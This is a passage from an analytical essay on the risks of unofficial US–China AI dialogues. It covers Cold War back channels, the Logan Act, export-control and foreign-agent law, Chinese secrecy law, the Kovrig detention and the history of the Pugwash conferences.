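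That evening Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a warning and an assurance about the Jupiters, after the president and his top advisers had discussed what he would say. The American Interest therefore counts this meeting as an official channel. It also mentions a third channel, in which the KGB's Washington station chief suggested a settlement to an ABC reporter, John Scali, on 26 October. It has never become clear whether the station chief was acting on instructions.

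Slate views the Bolshakov channel more favorably. The channel may have helped persuade Moscow to withdraw its tanks from a standoff in Berlin in 1961, and it gave the Kennedys a way to propose a neutral Laos before Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on one in Vienna. Of these episodes, the exchange on 23 October most closely resembles what could go wrong at an AI dialogue, because private citizens conveyed an idea without their president's approval to a foreign listener who had good reason to think he had approved it.

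### Two sets of official talks on nuclear arms

Confusion also arose in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), although everybody involved spoke for a government. Formal negotiations began in November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, began negotiating on the same subject with Dobrynin. He and Nixon hid this from Smith and the secretaries of state and defence. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, describes the concealment using Nixon's secret recordings.

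The two countries mainly disagreed over whether to limit missile defences first or to limit offensive missiles at the same time. Kissinger insisted on linking the two limits. Soviet negotiators in Vienna then formally proposed terms he had already rejected in private. Nixon and Kissinger were angry because they thought the Soviets were trying to use one channel to undercut the other. Smith's delegation could not point out the contradiction because it did not know about the private channel.

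Kissinger told Smith about the breakthrough on 19 May 1971, one day before Nixon announced it on television. The Russian version of the announcement used "treaty" where the English one had "agreement". Soviet negotiators soon argued that the freeze on offensive missiles could wait until the two sides had fully negotiated the agreement on missile defences. According to Kissinger, American officials who had been left out were also telling reporters that missile defences would come first.

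Even a professional at the negotiating table could struggle to interpret a remark, and someone at a seminar who hears a scholar use an unexpected word has much less information to work with. At one session a Soviet general read out a paper that said a freeze on land-based missiles alone would be "sufficient", whereas earlier Soviet statements had called it inappropriate to include submarine missiles at that stage. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith told Kissinger privately that he was keeping the episode out of normal reports because its "significance is unclear" and it might raise false hopes.

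The two channels were still causing problems at the end. Kissinger made a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972. On 21 May, the day before the summit there, Kissinger (1972) told Smith in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the United States could not accept 48 modern submarines as the Soviet starting point and that the figure should be about 41 to 43. In a hurried message about the submarine terms, Smith found it easier to list his conditions than to turn them into an agreement "that could be explained logically". The State Department's Office of the Historian finds that the two men's exchanges often show "a dialogue of miscommunication". A government study in the Reagan Library summarizes the summit's results as "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion".

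The two countries did sign a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. *At the Summit, Achieving Détente* describes the summit itself as a product of the back channel, but cautions that such channels do not solve every problem.

A government can create mixed signals by sending an unofficial messenger ahead of its negotiators. In the late summer of 2026, Craig Mundie was reportedly sounding out Chinese counterparts while American officials prepared for talks with Beijing. If the American negotiators did not know exactly what he had suggested, their Chinese counterparts could have presented his suggestions as offers Washington had already made.

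### The Swiss fax from Tehran

A few weeks after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, faxed Washington a one-page "Roadmap" that listed the aims of Iran and the United States. Switzerland represented American interests in Iran because the United States had no embassy there. Iran would discuss its nuclear programme, its links to armed groups and its hostility to Israel. In return it wanted security guarantees and an end to sanctions. In the text in *Iran's 'Golden Offer' of 2003* (2020), the United States agrees only that Iran "puts the following aims on the agenda", so the document was closer to a plan for talks than to a finished deal.

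According to a Washington Post report quoted by The Washington Note, Guldimann wrote in his cover letter that Iran's supreme leader, president and foreign minister had reviewed and approved the document. Years later, people who had dealt with the fax still disagreed about whether this was true. Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax* collects interviews with several of them.

Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East at the National Security Council, considered the offer fully authorized. He compared it to the messages that China's premier sent through Pakistan in 1971 before Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing. But Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said Guldimann wanted better relations so badly that American officials wondered "where the Iranian message ended and the Swiss message may begin". They had also formed a different impression from American contacts with senior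 Iranian intelligence officials.

Iranians disagreed too. Mohammad Ali Abtahi, a former vice president, would not say whether all levels of the leadership had approved the offer. The editor of the newspaper Kayhan was certain that the supreme leader had not, and suspected that Guldimann had written the fax himself. Middle East Forum's *The Guldimann Memorandum*, which argues against the idea of a missed opportunity, also calls the offer Guldimann's own proposal. It reports that Guldimann told Americans the Iranian leadership agreed with 85 to 90% of the text, but that he did not know which parts the leadership disputed. Gary Sick, a former White House aide, said he had talked to the people who drafted the offer, and that they had presented it to all the key leaders.

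Other messages from Iran made the fax harder to interpret. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's May 2003 Offer* (2006) lists an approach by Iranian UN representative Javad Zarif, a message through the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and tentative inquiries by envoys in Sweden and Britain. It also attributes the lack of a reply to disagreement inside the Bush administration over Iran policy, so a clearer signature might not have brought one. An unnamed official said the administration had rebuked the Swiss for exceeding their mandate.

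Patrick Clawson, a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, thought the choice of messenger showed that Iran wasn't serious. Zarif met the American envoy Zalmay Khalilzad a week after the offer and could have handed it over then. But the same argument applies to the Americans, since Khalilzad could easily have asked Zarif whether his government stood by the fax.

Guldimann was a serving ambassador with a formal role as a messenger. Most participants in AI dialogues hold no such position, but they often share his hope for better relations. After two days of friendly talks, an organizer who sums up what "the Chinese side" would accept may leave out the points it disputed.

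### Sarah Beran's trial run

Ideas that start in an unofficial meeting can also reach official negotiations without much confusion. In 2022, for example, China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran's team at the National Security Council used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about how senior the officials in any new talks should be and what they would discuss. "And then we took it back into the formal channels," Beran told NPR. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

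The people who suggested these ideas could back them. The subject was narrow, and nobody had to rely on what they heard at a seminar, because official negotiators would settle the terms. Robert Kennedy's journalists had none of these advantages. Still, this is one side's account of a success, and Beran does not say whether the Chinese participants knew where the ideas came from. The governments might have resumed the talks without this preparation.

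Success can also lead people to misread later suggestions. A Chinese participant who knows this story has reason to wonder whether the next suggestion from an American professor comes from the White House. In the illustration, knowing the story moves the listener from 10% sure of the speaker's authority towards 80%, even if the idea was the professor's own.

### Is deniability worth the confusion?

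Governments often use unofficial channels because they can later deny what they said. After the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to take back a letter that would have put their understanding in writing, and gave his word instead. A written deal could have hurt the Kennedys at home. Dobrynin's telegram, published by the National Security Archive, quotes Kennedy as saying that the missile affair had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels of contact".

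Vali Nasr, a scholar of Iran, told Frontline that Iran's reformists took a similar risk in 2003. Iran had cooperated with the United States over Afghanistan, but President Bush then included it in an "axis of evil". Hardliners concluded that concessions were pointless, so the reformists needed some sign of American interest before they could openly commit themselves. Clawson objected that Tehran could disavow the man who wrote the offer, which gave Washington a reason to ignore it. Both points are sound. The reformists had reason to avoid an open commitment, but the other side learns less from a speaker whose government can easily disown him.

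A government can get some of this protection without confusing the listener. When Robert Kennedy met an undercover Soviet officer in December 1960, he stressed that he was giving the future president's position as well as his own opinion. Moscow knew whose views it was hearing, even though the American public knew nothing of what he said. Dobrynin likewise knew that Kissinger spoke for Nixon. Secrecy protected both presidents from criticism at home, but it caused trouble when they kept their own negotiators uninformed.

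Leaving the listener unsure is useful mainly when a government is undecided and wants to explore an idea without being held to it. This uncertainty is fairly safe if the listener can ask through official channels before acting. In the long gap after the Geneva talks, a Chinese official who heard an American idea about AI had no regular forum for checking it. The standing dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 could provide one, but only if Washington knows what it wants. Scott Kennedy, who works on China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that month that leadership was missing and that unofficial talks could not make up for it.

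## Do participants break the law?

An American who presses a proposal on a foreign official at a dialogue may technically be committing a crime under the Logan Act (18 U.S.C. § 953), which has banned unauthorized private diplomacy since 1799. No civilian court has convicted anyone under it. Participants face more risk from newer American laws on exporting technology and acting for foreign governments. Those who live in China or travel there also face Chinese secrecy law, which is harsher and vaguer.

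### George Logan's mission

In 1798 the United States and France were close to war. French ships were seizing American merchant vessels, and three American envoys had failed to settle the quarrel. George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor and Quaker from the opposition Republican party, sailed for France on 12 June to try to settle it himself. His friend Thomas Jefferson, the vice president, had given him a certificate of citizenship. Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, met him, and France freed American sailors and lifted its embargo on American ships. The Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015) notes that the French government had already decided it was wise to relax tensions, so it is unclear how much Logan achieved.

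Logan came home to an angry government. The secretary of state told him that the French decree was illusory, and President John Adams asked Congress to act against the "temerity and impertinence" of people who interfered in dealings with France. According to the Justice Department, Adams also believed that Logan had encouraged the French to delay peace talks until after the next presidential election. The Logan Act became law on 30 January 1799. Good intentions are probably no defence under the Act, because Congress passed it in response to a man who wanted peace and may have helped to get it.

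### What the Act forbids

The Federalist Society's *The Logan Act* breaks the offence into three elements: the communication, the lack of authority and the purpose. The speaker's citizenship makes a fourth. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. The speaker is an American citizen. The Act applies to citizens anywhere in the world, so meeting in Singapore makes no difference. It doesn't cover Chinese participants, or a Canadian such as Yoshua Bengio.
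2. The speaker communicated, directly or indirectly, with a foreign government or one of its officers or agents.
3. The speaker had no authority from the United States.
4. The speaker intended to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American "measures".

The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. The law exempts citizens who seek redress from a foreign government for an injury they have suffered themselves.

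The second element is harder to apply to China than to most countries. A professor at a public university is not obviously an agent of the state, but Xue Lan of Tsinghua is also a counsellor to China's cabinet. The word "indirectly" could cover a message that an American expects a Chinese scholar to pass on to a ministry.

The Act also leaves open what counts as authority. Jack Shanahan's team met Pentagon officials before its trip to Thailand, which is not the same as permission to negotiate. But an American who floated ideas at the request of Sarah Beran's team at the National Security Council could reasonably claim authority.

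### Two indictments

In 1803, Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, wrote a newspaper article under the name "A Western American" arguing for a separate western nation allied to France. A grand jury indicted him, but the prosecutor took the case no further. The United States bought Louisiana from France later that year, which made the idea obsolete.

The other defendant was Jonas Levy, an American merchant with an interest in a railway across southern Mexico. He wrote to Mexico's president urging him to reject a treaty that would have favoured a rival group of American investors. Prosecutors dropped the case after the president declined to hand over the original letter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) found no later indictment. It dates the case to 1853, while other accounts give 1852.

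Government lawyers have occasionally explained why they thought somebody had not broken the law. In 1975 the State Department considered a visit to Cuba by Senators John Sparkman and George McGovern, and saw nothing in the Act to stop members of Congress from talking to foreign officials as part of their legislative duties. McGovern had told the Cubans that he could not negotiate and had come "to listen and learn". A year later the department considered Richard Nixon's trip to China as a private citizen and found no reason to believe he had the intent the Act prohibits.

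The Nixon letter is the closest thing to official reassurance for an American who visits Beijing and talks to people in power. Its reassurance is limited because the State Department gives opinions on the Act, but the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute. The State Department has also occasionally enforced the Act by suspending passports or restricting travel, which could end the career of a scholar who works on China even without a prosecution.

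### Would a prosecution succeed?

The Act punishes people for what they say, so under modern First Amendment law the government would have to show that a prosecution was necessary to serve a compelling interest. It would probably argue that the country must speak with one voice abroad. A court might accept that interest but doubt that jailing a farmer for a newspaper article was necessary to protect it.

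Another objection is vagueness. A criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials choose their targets arbitrarily. Only one court seems to have considered whether the Logan Act is too vague, in *Waldron v. British Petroleum* (1964). An American businessman had sued oil companies for blocking his purchases of Iranian oil, and they replied that he had broken the Act to get his contract. The judge called the words "defeat" and "measures" vague and invited Congress to choose better ones. He didn't have to decide whether the Act was constitutional, because the companies could not show that the businessman had tried to thwart a clearly stated American policy, as opposed to officials' opinions and attitudes.

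The businessman also argued that the Act had lapsed through disuse. The judge rejected this, quoting a line from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* about a law that had slept but not died. In a 1966 article, the legal scholar Detlev Vagts asked whether the Act was a "paper tiger or sleeping giant" and proposed replacing it with a duty to register. Daniel Rice called its history "nonenforcement by accretion" in 2018. Congress has had chances to repeal it. In the late 1970s Senator Edward Kennedy left it out of a bill to rewrite the criminal code, but put it back to stop a colleague from prolonging the debate.

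Some scholars think courts could uphold the Act. They argue that "measures" historically meant a concrete plan, that courts must read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and that the intent requirement excludes most innocent conversations. A federal court in 1951 also seemed to assume the Act was valid when it upheld the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

The most useful precedent for a prosecutor is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The Supreme Court held that the government could ban this as material support for terrorists, partly because Congress and the executive had made detailed findings that even benign help strengthens such groups. Nobody has made similar findings about private diplomacy, and the Logan Act restricts a much wider range of speech.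 A prosecution over a seminar would therefore probably fail, but the defendant might spend years and a great deal of money fighting it.

### Three conversations in Beijing

American scientists who compare published methods for testing AI systems with Chinese colleagues are almost certainly safe, even if a ministry official is listening. They may hope China will test its models more carefully, but that is not a position in a dispute with the United States. The line could become less clear as governments discuss the same subjects. Before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent and He Lifeng planned to discuss standards for testing advanced models. For an American, lobbying a Chinese negotiator about those standards that week would be different from comparing methods.

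An expert who urges a Chinese official to accept an American proposal comes closer to breaking the Act, which has no exception for people who support their own government. If the proposal concerns a dispute and the expert acted without authority, all four elements could be present. Prosecuting someone for agreeing with the president would be strange, but officials might still object to her help because she could make Washington look desperate for a deal or describe the offer as more generous than it is. If the White House asked her to make the approach, she has authority and does not break the Act.

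The riskiest conversation is one in which an American urges a Chinese official to resist American chip controls. The two governments already dispute these controls, and the Chinese delegation quickly turned to them at the Geneva talks in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The controls are also published regulations, so they would probably pass the *Waldron* judge's test of a clearly stated policy. Levy was indicted for similarly urging a foreign president to refuse what the U.S. government wanted.

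Whether a participant breaks the law can depend on exactly what she says and why. An American who says that chip controls are a mistake is giving an opinion, which she could also publish in a newspaper that Chinese officials read. If she advises a ministry on how to get around the controls or make Washington drop them, she is helping a foreign government in a dispute. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Holder*, which left independent advocacy for a banned group legal but not advice to the group.

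### Accusations without a trial

Politicians use the Act mainly to accuse each other. Ronald Reagan suggested that Jesse Jackson had violated it by travelling to Syria, Cuba and Nicaragua in 1984, and in 2015 critics accused 47 senators of violating it by writing to Iran's leaders about a nuclear deal. Neither case led to official penalties.

John Kerry's case went further. Kerry, who had negotiated the nuclear deal with Iran as secretary of state, met Iran's foreign minister several times after leaving office, while President Trump was abandoning the deal. Trump said in 2019 that Kerry should be prosecuted under the Logan Act. Geoffrey Berman, then the US attorney in Manhattan, wrote in his 2022 memoir *Holding the Line* that the Justice Department had asked his office to investigate Kerry soon after Trump complained about him on Twitter. By Berman's account, his office investigated for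 about a year before declining to bring charges, and prosecutors in Maryland later declined too. An investigation like that would be harder on a computer scientist who needs federal grants and a security clearance than on a former secretary of state.

The Logan Act has also deterred people whom nobody had accused. In *United States v. Murphy*, a military case, an American soldier faced a court martial for crimes committed abroad. West Germany, which had no death penalty, had declined to try him. His lawyer wanted to persuade the German authorities to reconsider, but after researching the question and asking other military lawyers, he concluded that the Act prohibited it. The soldier later argued, unsuccessfully, that this mistake had deprived him of an effective defence.

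A private citizen cannot sue someone for violating the Act. One federal court held in 2010 that only the State Department suffers legal harm from a violation and only the attorney general can prosecute one. This protects participants from such lawsuits by rival think tanks, but not from bad publicity.

As recently as May 2026, some of Trump's supporters accused Barack Obama of violating the Logan Act after he met Canada's prime minister while in Toronto to give a speech. The Hindustan Times' *Why Obama's Canada visit, Carney meeting is not a Logan Act violation* found no evidence that he had negotiated anything.

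People who attacked contact on AI that year mostly did not cite the Logan Act. Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to Bernie Sanders's April panel with Chinese scientists, according to Semafor. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House intel chair calls Sanders a national security threat over AI panel*. The critics Fox News quoted did not mention the Logan Act, and no public charge under it over an AI dialogue seems to have attracted attention in 2025 or 2026. Critics may prefer the phrase "national security threat" because it is easier to understand and they can use it without showing the elements of an offence.

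For scientists, this kind of suspicion may be the more realistic risk. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see meetings between American and Chinese experts as improper dealings with an adversary, which could damage participants' careers and credibility. Officials may also see the meetings as unauthorized attempts to influence foreign policy. Either reaction would reduce the influence that people worried about AI risk have at home.

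### When a conversation counts as an export

Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, people can export technical knowledge by talking. An American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Beijing has exported it, and may need a licence. She may need the same licence to explain it to him in Boston, which the rules call a "deemed export". The penalty for a deliberate violation is up to 20 years in prison.

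Two exclusions protect most academic conversation:

- Published information falls outside the regulations. That covers journal articles, public websites and talks at conferences open to the interested public.
- So does fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish. They must intend to publish, and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

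A professor can therefore discuss a draft paper that she plans to publish. The head of safety at an AI company usually can't rely on either exclusion when she describes a method that her employer keeps secret. Describing the method at a closed meeting doesn't make it public, because the host chooses the guests and may ask them to keep the discussion confidential.

Whether a participant needs a licence depends on the technology and on who is listening. The American control lists focus on hardware and leave out most methods for training a language model. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The main change in November 2026 was a new rule to restrict remote access to advanced American processors and servers. Much of the know-how that critics fear will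 leak at a dialogue could therefore pass legally to a Chinese university. An American engineer would run a greater legal risk by discussing verification devices built into advanced chips, because the design of such chips is on the lists.

Whether a participant breaks the law can depend more on the listener's employer than on the topic. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, so Americans now need a licence to give the academy any technology covered by export regulations, even if it is ordinary. Guest and colleagues had described the academy in 2023 as a quasi-government body and a leading developer of AI. In March 2024 it hosted a session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. An organizer who repeated that event now would have to watch much more closely what the Americans said about unpublished work.

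Separate rules on military technology bar nearly all transfers to China. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year sentence in 2009 for sharing data from an Air Force drone project with research assistants from China and Iran. Engineers at meetings on autonomous weapons run a similar risk, because they may know unpublished details of weapons programmes.

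An employee can also face legal trouble without breaking export law. Her contract probably forbids her to reveal company secrets, and American law punishes people who steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors used that law against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of copying files about the company's AI infrastructure while working with Chinese firms. In May 2026 Sanders called on Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). The two presidents could relax their own governments' rules, but scientists at private companies would still need their employers' consent.

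Congress could make the rules much stricter. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, a bill to stop Americans from advancing AI capabilities in China. A ban that broad could conflict with joint safety work, since some safety techniques also make models more useful.

### Speaking for somebody else

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who try to influence American policy or opinion for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities. It doesn't forbid them to exert that influence. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or an individual. An agent is somebody who acts at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. Covington's *FARA: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) warns that a person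 can become an agent without a contract or payment, because the word "request" is so broad.

Suppose a Chinese scholar at a dialogue asks an American to tell the White House that Beijing would accept inspections in return for looser chip controls, and the American does so. He is trying to influence policy, and a foreigner asked him to. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that a "request" lies somewhere between a command and a plea, so one friendly suggestion probably isn't enough. A regular arrangement, in which the scholar supplies messages and the American delivers them, would be much harder to defend. If the American comes home convinced that inspections are a good idea and argues for them, he is speaking for himself.

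FARA exempts people engaged only in genuine academic or scientific work, but under Justice Department regulations they lose the exemption if they engage in political activities for their foreign principal. A computer scientist who explains her research is exempt, but she may not be if she lobbies Congress at her Chinese co-host's request. Registering as an agent of the Chinese institute would keep her within the law, but few people in Washington would then take her advice on China.

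Deliberately failing to register can bring up to five years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some violations are misdemeanours with a maximum of six months, and the attorney general can also ask a court to order someone to register.

In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which would exclude nearly all think-tank work. But in September a presidential memorandum made non-governmental organizations with close ties to foreign governments or citizens a new enforcement priority, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. An American non-profit that runs a dialogue with a Chinese state university could fit that description.

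The FARA regulations may soon change. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would adopt many of the changes it had proposed in January 2025, including wider exemptions for companies and law firms, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). On 23 November, Bowman and Ginsburg (2026) still called the changes likely in *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime*. A 2025 bill would require some non-profits to register if they take money from a "foreign country of concern", according to *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. Such a law could apply to an American host that let a Chinese partner pay for a meeting.

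On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded foreign agents that they could go to prison for failing to register or notify the government. Two days earlier Trump had written of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) connected the two statements and argued that the real targets were ordinary Americans. *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (Hampton, 2026) pointed out that the warning named nobody and did not mention AI. The warning also promised to respect free speech. The timing supports Klippenstein's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Still, an American scientist who had just returned from Beijing with doubts about the pace of AI development might understandably worry about the warning.

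Section 951 of title 18 is harsher and narrower. It sets a maximum of ten years in prison for anyone who acts in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors do not have to show that the agent obtained a secret or tried to influence policy. Cases usually involve clandestine work, information gathering or buying technology, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Reminds Public Of Penalties For Unregistered Foreign Agents*. Dickson Yeo, the recruiter with the fake consultancy, pleaded guilty under this law. Pickard's *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues* reports that in May 2026 a jury convicted Lu Jianwang, a New Yorker who had run an unofficial Chinese police station in Manhattan.

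Both laws apply to foreigners as well as citizens. A Chinese scholar who comes to Washington with a list of questions from a ministry might, on a strict reading, be an agent who has failed to give notice. Prosecutors would probably want evidence of more secretive conduct, but he can't know in advance how secretive it would have to be.

### Chinese secrecy law

China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The earlier version focused on state secrets and intelligence. The new one also covers other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining those interests. Security officers may inspect a suspect's electronic devices and stop the suspect from leaving the country. They can detain people for up to 15 days for acts too minor to count as crimes. Under the criminal code, anyone who supplies secrets or intelligence to foreigners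 can go to prison for life.

A revised State Secrets Law followed on 1 May 2024. It requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it got out. People in classified posts need permission to travel abroad, and some restrictions continue after they leave the job.

An American can look up whether a technology is on a control list, but a Chinese participant has no comparable way to find out which facts his government considers sensitive, and some may become sensitive after he has mentioned them. An engineer who accidentally reveals that his employer is short of chips might lose his job in the United States, while in China, if he worked for a state laboratory, he might draw the attention of the security services. China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, such as content recommendation systems, so a technical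 answer could break trade rules.

In May 2023 China's security services raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that put paying clients in touch with Chinese specialists, and state television accused foreign clients of using such firms to obtain secrets. An unpaid seminar is different, but it also lets foreigners question Chinese insiders. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chinese scholars have to consider such warnings when Americans invite them to discuss AI.

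The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were discouraging AI entrepreneurs from visiting the United States. Officials feared leaks, and also worried that Washington might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Beijing can also stop people from leaving. According to Fox News, Representative Pat Harrigan wrote in April 2026 that China had kept the founders of the AI company Manus in the country while it reviewed, and eventually blocked, the company's sale to Meta.

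### Michael Kovrig

The fear of detention comes from a case in which both countries saw themselves as the victim. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. Nine days later Chinese state security officers detained two Canadians. Michael Spavor was a businessman who arranged trips to North Korea, and Michael Kovrig was a diplomat on unpaid leave working as an analyst for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that studies armed conflicts.

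Kovrig's job was to talk to Chinese officials and scholars and write about what he learned. China accused him of gathering sensitive information for foreign clients through his contacts. He spent nearly six months in solitary confinement and later described interrogations lasting up to nine hours a day. A court tried him behind closed doors in March 2021 and never announced a verdict. China released both men on 24 September 2021, hours after Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and left Canada.

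The timing strongly suggests that China was holding Kovrig in exchange for Meng, whatever he had done. Chinese officials denied any connection and said the courts were handling the espionage case, just as Canada said of the fraud case against Meng. The risk to someone invited to a dialogue in Beijing may therefore depend less on what they say there than on whether their government arrests someone important to China soon afterwards.

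Spavor later claimed that Kovrig had passed information from their conversations to the Canadian government and its allies without telling him, and that this had led to both arrests. Kovrig denied having been a spy. Canada settled with Spavor in 2024. Before joining the Crisis Group, Kovrig had served in a Canadian programme whose diplomats openly interview local contacts and send home reports, which intelligence agencies can read. Canada regarded this as ordinary diplomacy. An American who comes back from Beijing and tells old colleagues at the Pentagon what he heard would probably also call that ordinary diplomacy, but Chinese law is broad enough for the security services to call it spying.

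## What happened when Cold War scientists met?

Historians can read some of the instructions that participants carried to Cold War meetings, and some of the reports they filed afterwards, because several governments have opened their archives. Outsiders have no access to such documents from the AI dialogues. The best-documented Cold War case is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, whose critics had much the same suspicions as critics of AI dialogues have now.

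In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London, signed by eleven scientists including Albert Einstein, that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist who paid for the meeting. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) collects work by historians who have studied the conferences from both sides of the Iron Curtain.

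### Who chose the participants

The conferences' Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Its senior American and British members wanted Western scientists from both the left and the right. They also looked for people with friends in government, who could pass ideas to them and make the group look less like a communist front.

The four Soviet delegates who went to Nova Scotia in 1957 needed approval from the Presidium of the Central Committee, the Communist Party's top body. Their leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He had belonged to the party since 1932 and reported on his foreign trips to the Central Committee, and sometimes to Nikita Khrushchev. Two of the others were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as translator and aide, and according to the historian Fabian Lüscher,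 he also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

Guest and colleagues cite Pugwash as a precedent for AI dialogues in which the Chinese participants have closer government ties than the Americans. Some Western scientists saw the Soviet delegates' government ties as an advantage. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), believed that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government, and he valued them as a direct channel to Soviet policymakers.

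### What Moscow wanted

The Soviet delegates to the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, carried twelve pages of directives. Their main task was to persuade scientists to support a ban on nuclear weapons and tests. They were also instructed to present the new Soviet satellites as the start of an era in which humanity had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war, and to say that peaceful nuclear technology posed no danger to health. At the third conference, in the Austrian town of Kitzbühel, they were supposed to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. At the fourth, they had to dismiss Western doubts that anyone could detect underground and high-altitude tests.

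The party also used the conferences at home. A month after the first one, the Central Committee took Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's advice and ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and a mass meeting against nuclear weapons. In August, 198 scientists and scholars signed a statement that praised Pugwash and backed the Soviet proposal for a test moratorium without inspections. More than 2,000 gathered in Moscow for the meeting on 6 September 1957.

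Because Moscow concealed the directives and Pavlichenko's second job, this comes close to an influence operation. But the delegates did little to hide their loyalties. Topchiev opened the Kitzbühel conference by reading a telegram from Khrushchev, which some Western scientists took as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the official position. Topchiev told the Academy that he had persuaded them otherwise, and that the telegram showed how much influence scientists had on the government. He had good reason, though, to tell his superiors that the meeting had gone well.

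Ideas from the meetings did sometimes reach the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard proposed unofficial disarmament talks among ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev in June 1958, supported by the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme and the minister responsible for it. They attached a memorandum asking for a relaxation in almost every part of East–West relations. On 17 June the party leadership agreed to the talks, but they did not take place that year. The idea had more success in 1960.

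Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has worked in the Soviet archives, found that the Foreign Ministry at first preferred organizations more clearly friendly to communism than Pugwash. Khrushchev overruled the ministry after Szilard convinced him of Pugwash's value. Soviet scientists could therefore deliver the party line at a meeting and also bring home proposals from foreigners.

### Spies, secrets and a broken moratorium

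Pavlichenko was openly involved in Pugwash. He appears in the conference photographs on the cover of Kraft and Sachse's book, and he co-wrote three Soviet books about Pugwash. Paul Rubinson's history of the American group mentions no scientist whom the KGB recruited through a conference. That is weak evidence that it never happened, since such a case would be in intelligence files that remain largely closed.

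The American officials and senators whom Rubinson quotes complained about propaganda, not about participants giving away weapons secrets. Much of the technical discussion in the early years concerned how to detect a forbidden test, which does little to help anybody build a bomb. The directives for Lac Beauport suggest a different problem with disclosure. Moscow wanted its delegates to talk about Soviet rockets when its ability to hit the United States was still largely hypothetical. Americans who believed the boast had a reason to build more missiles.

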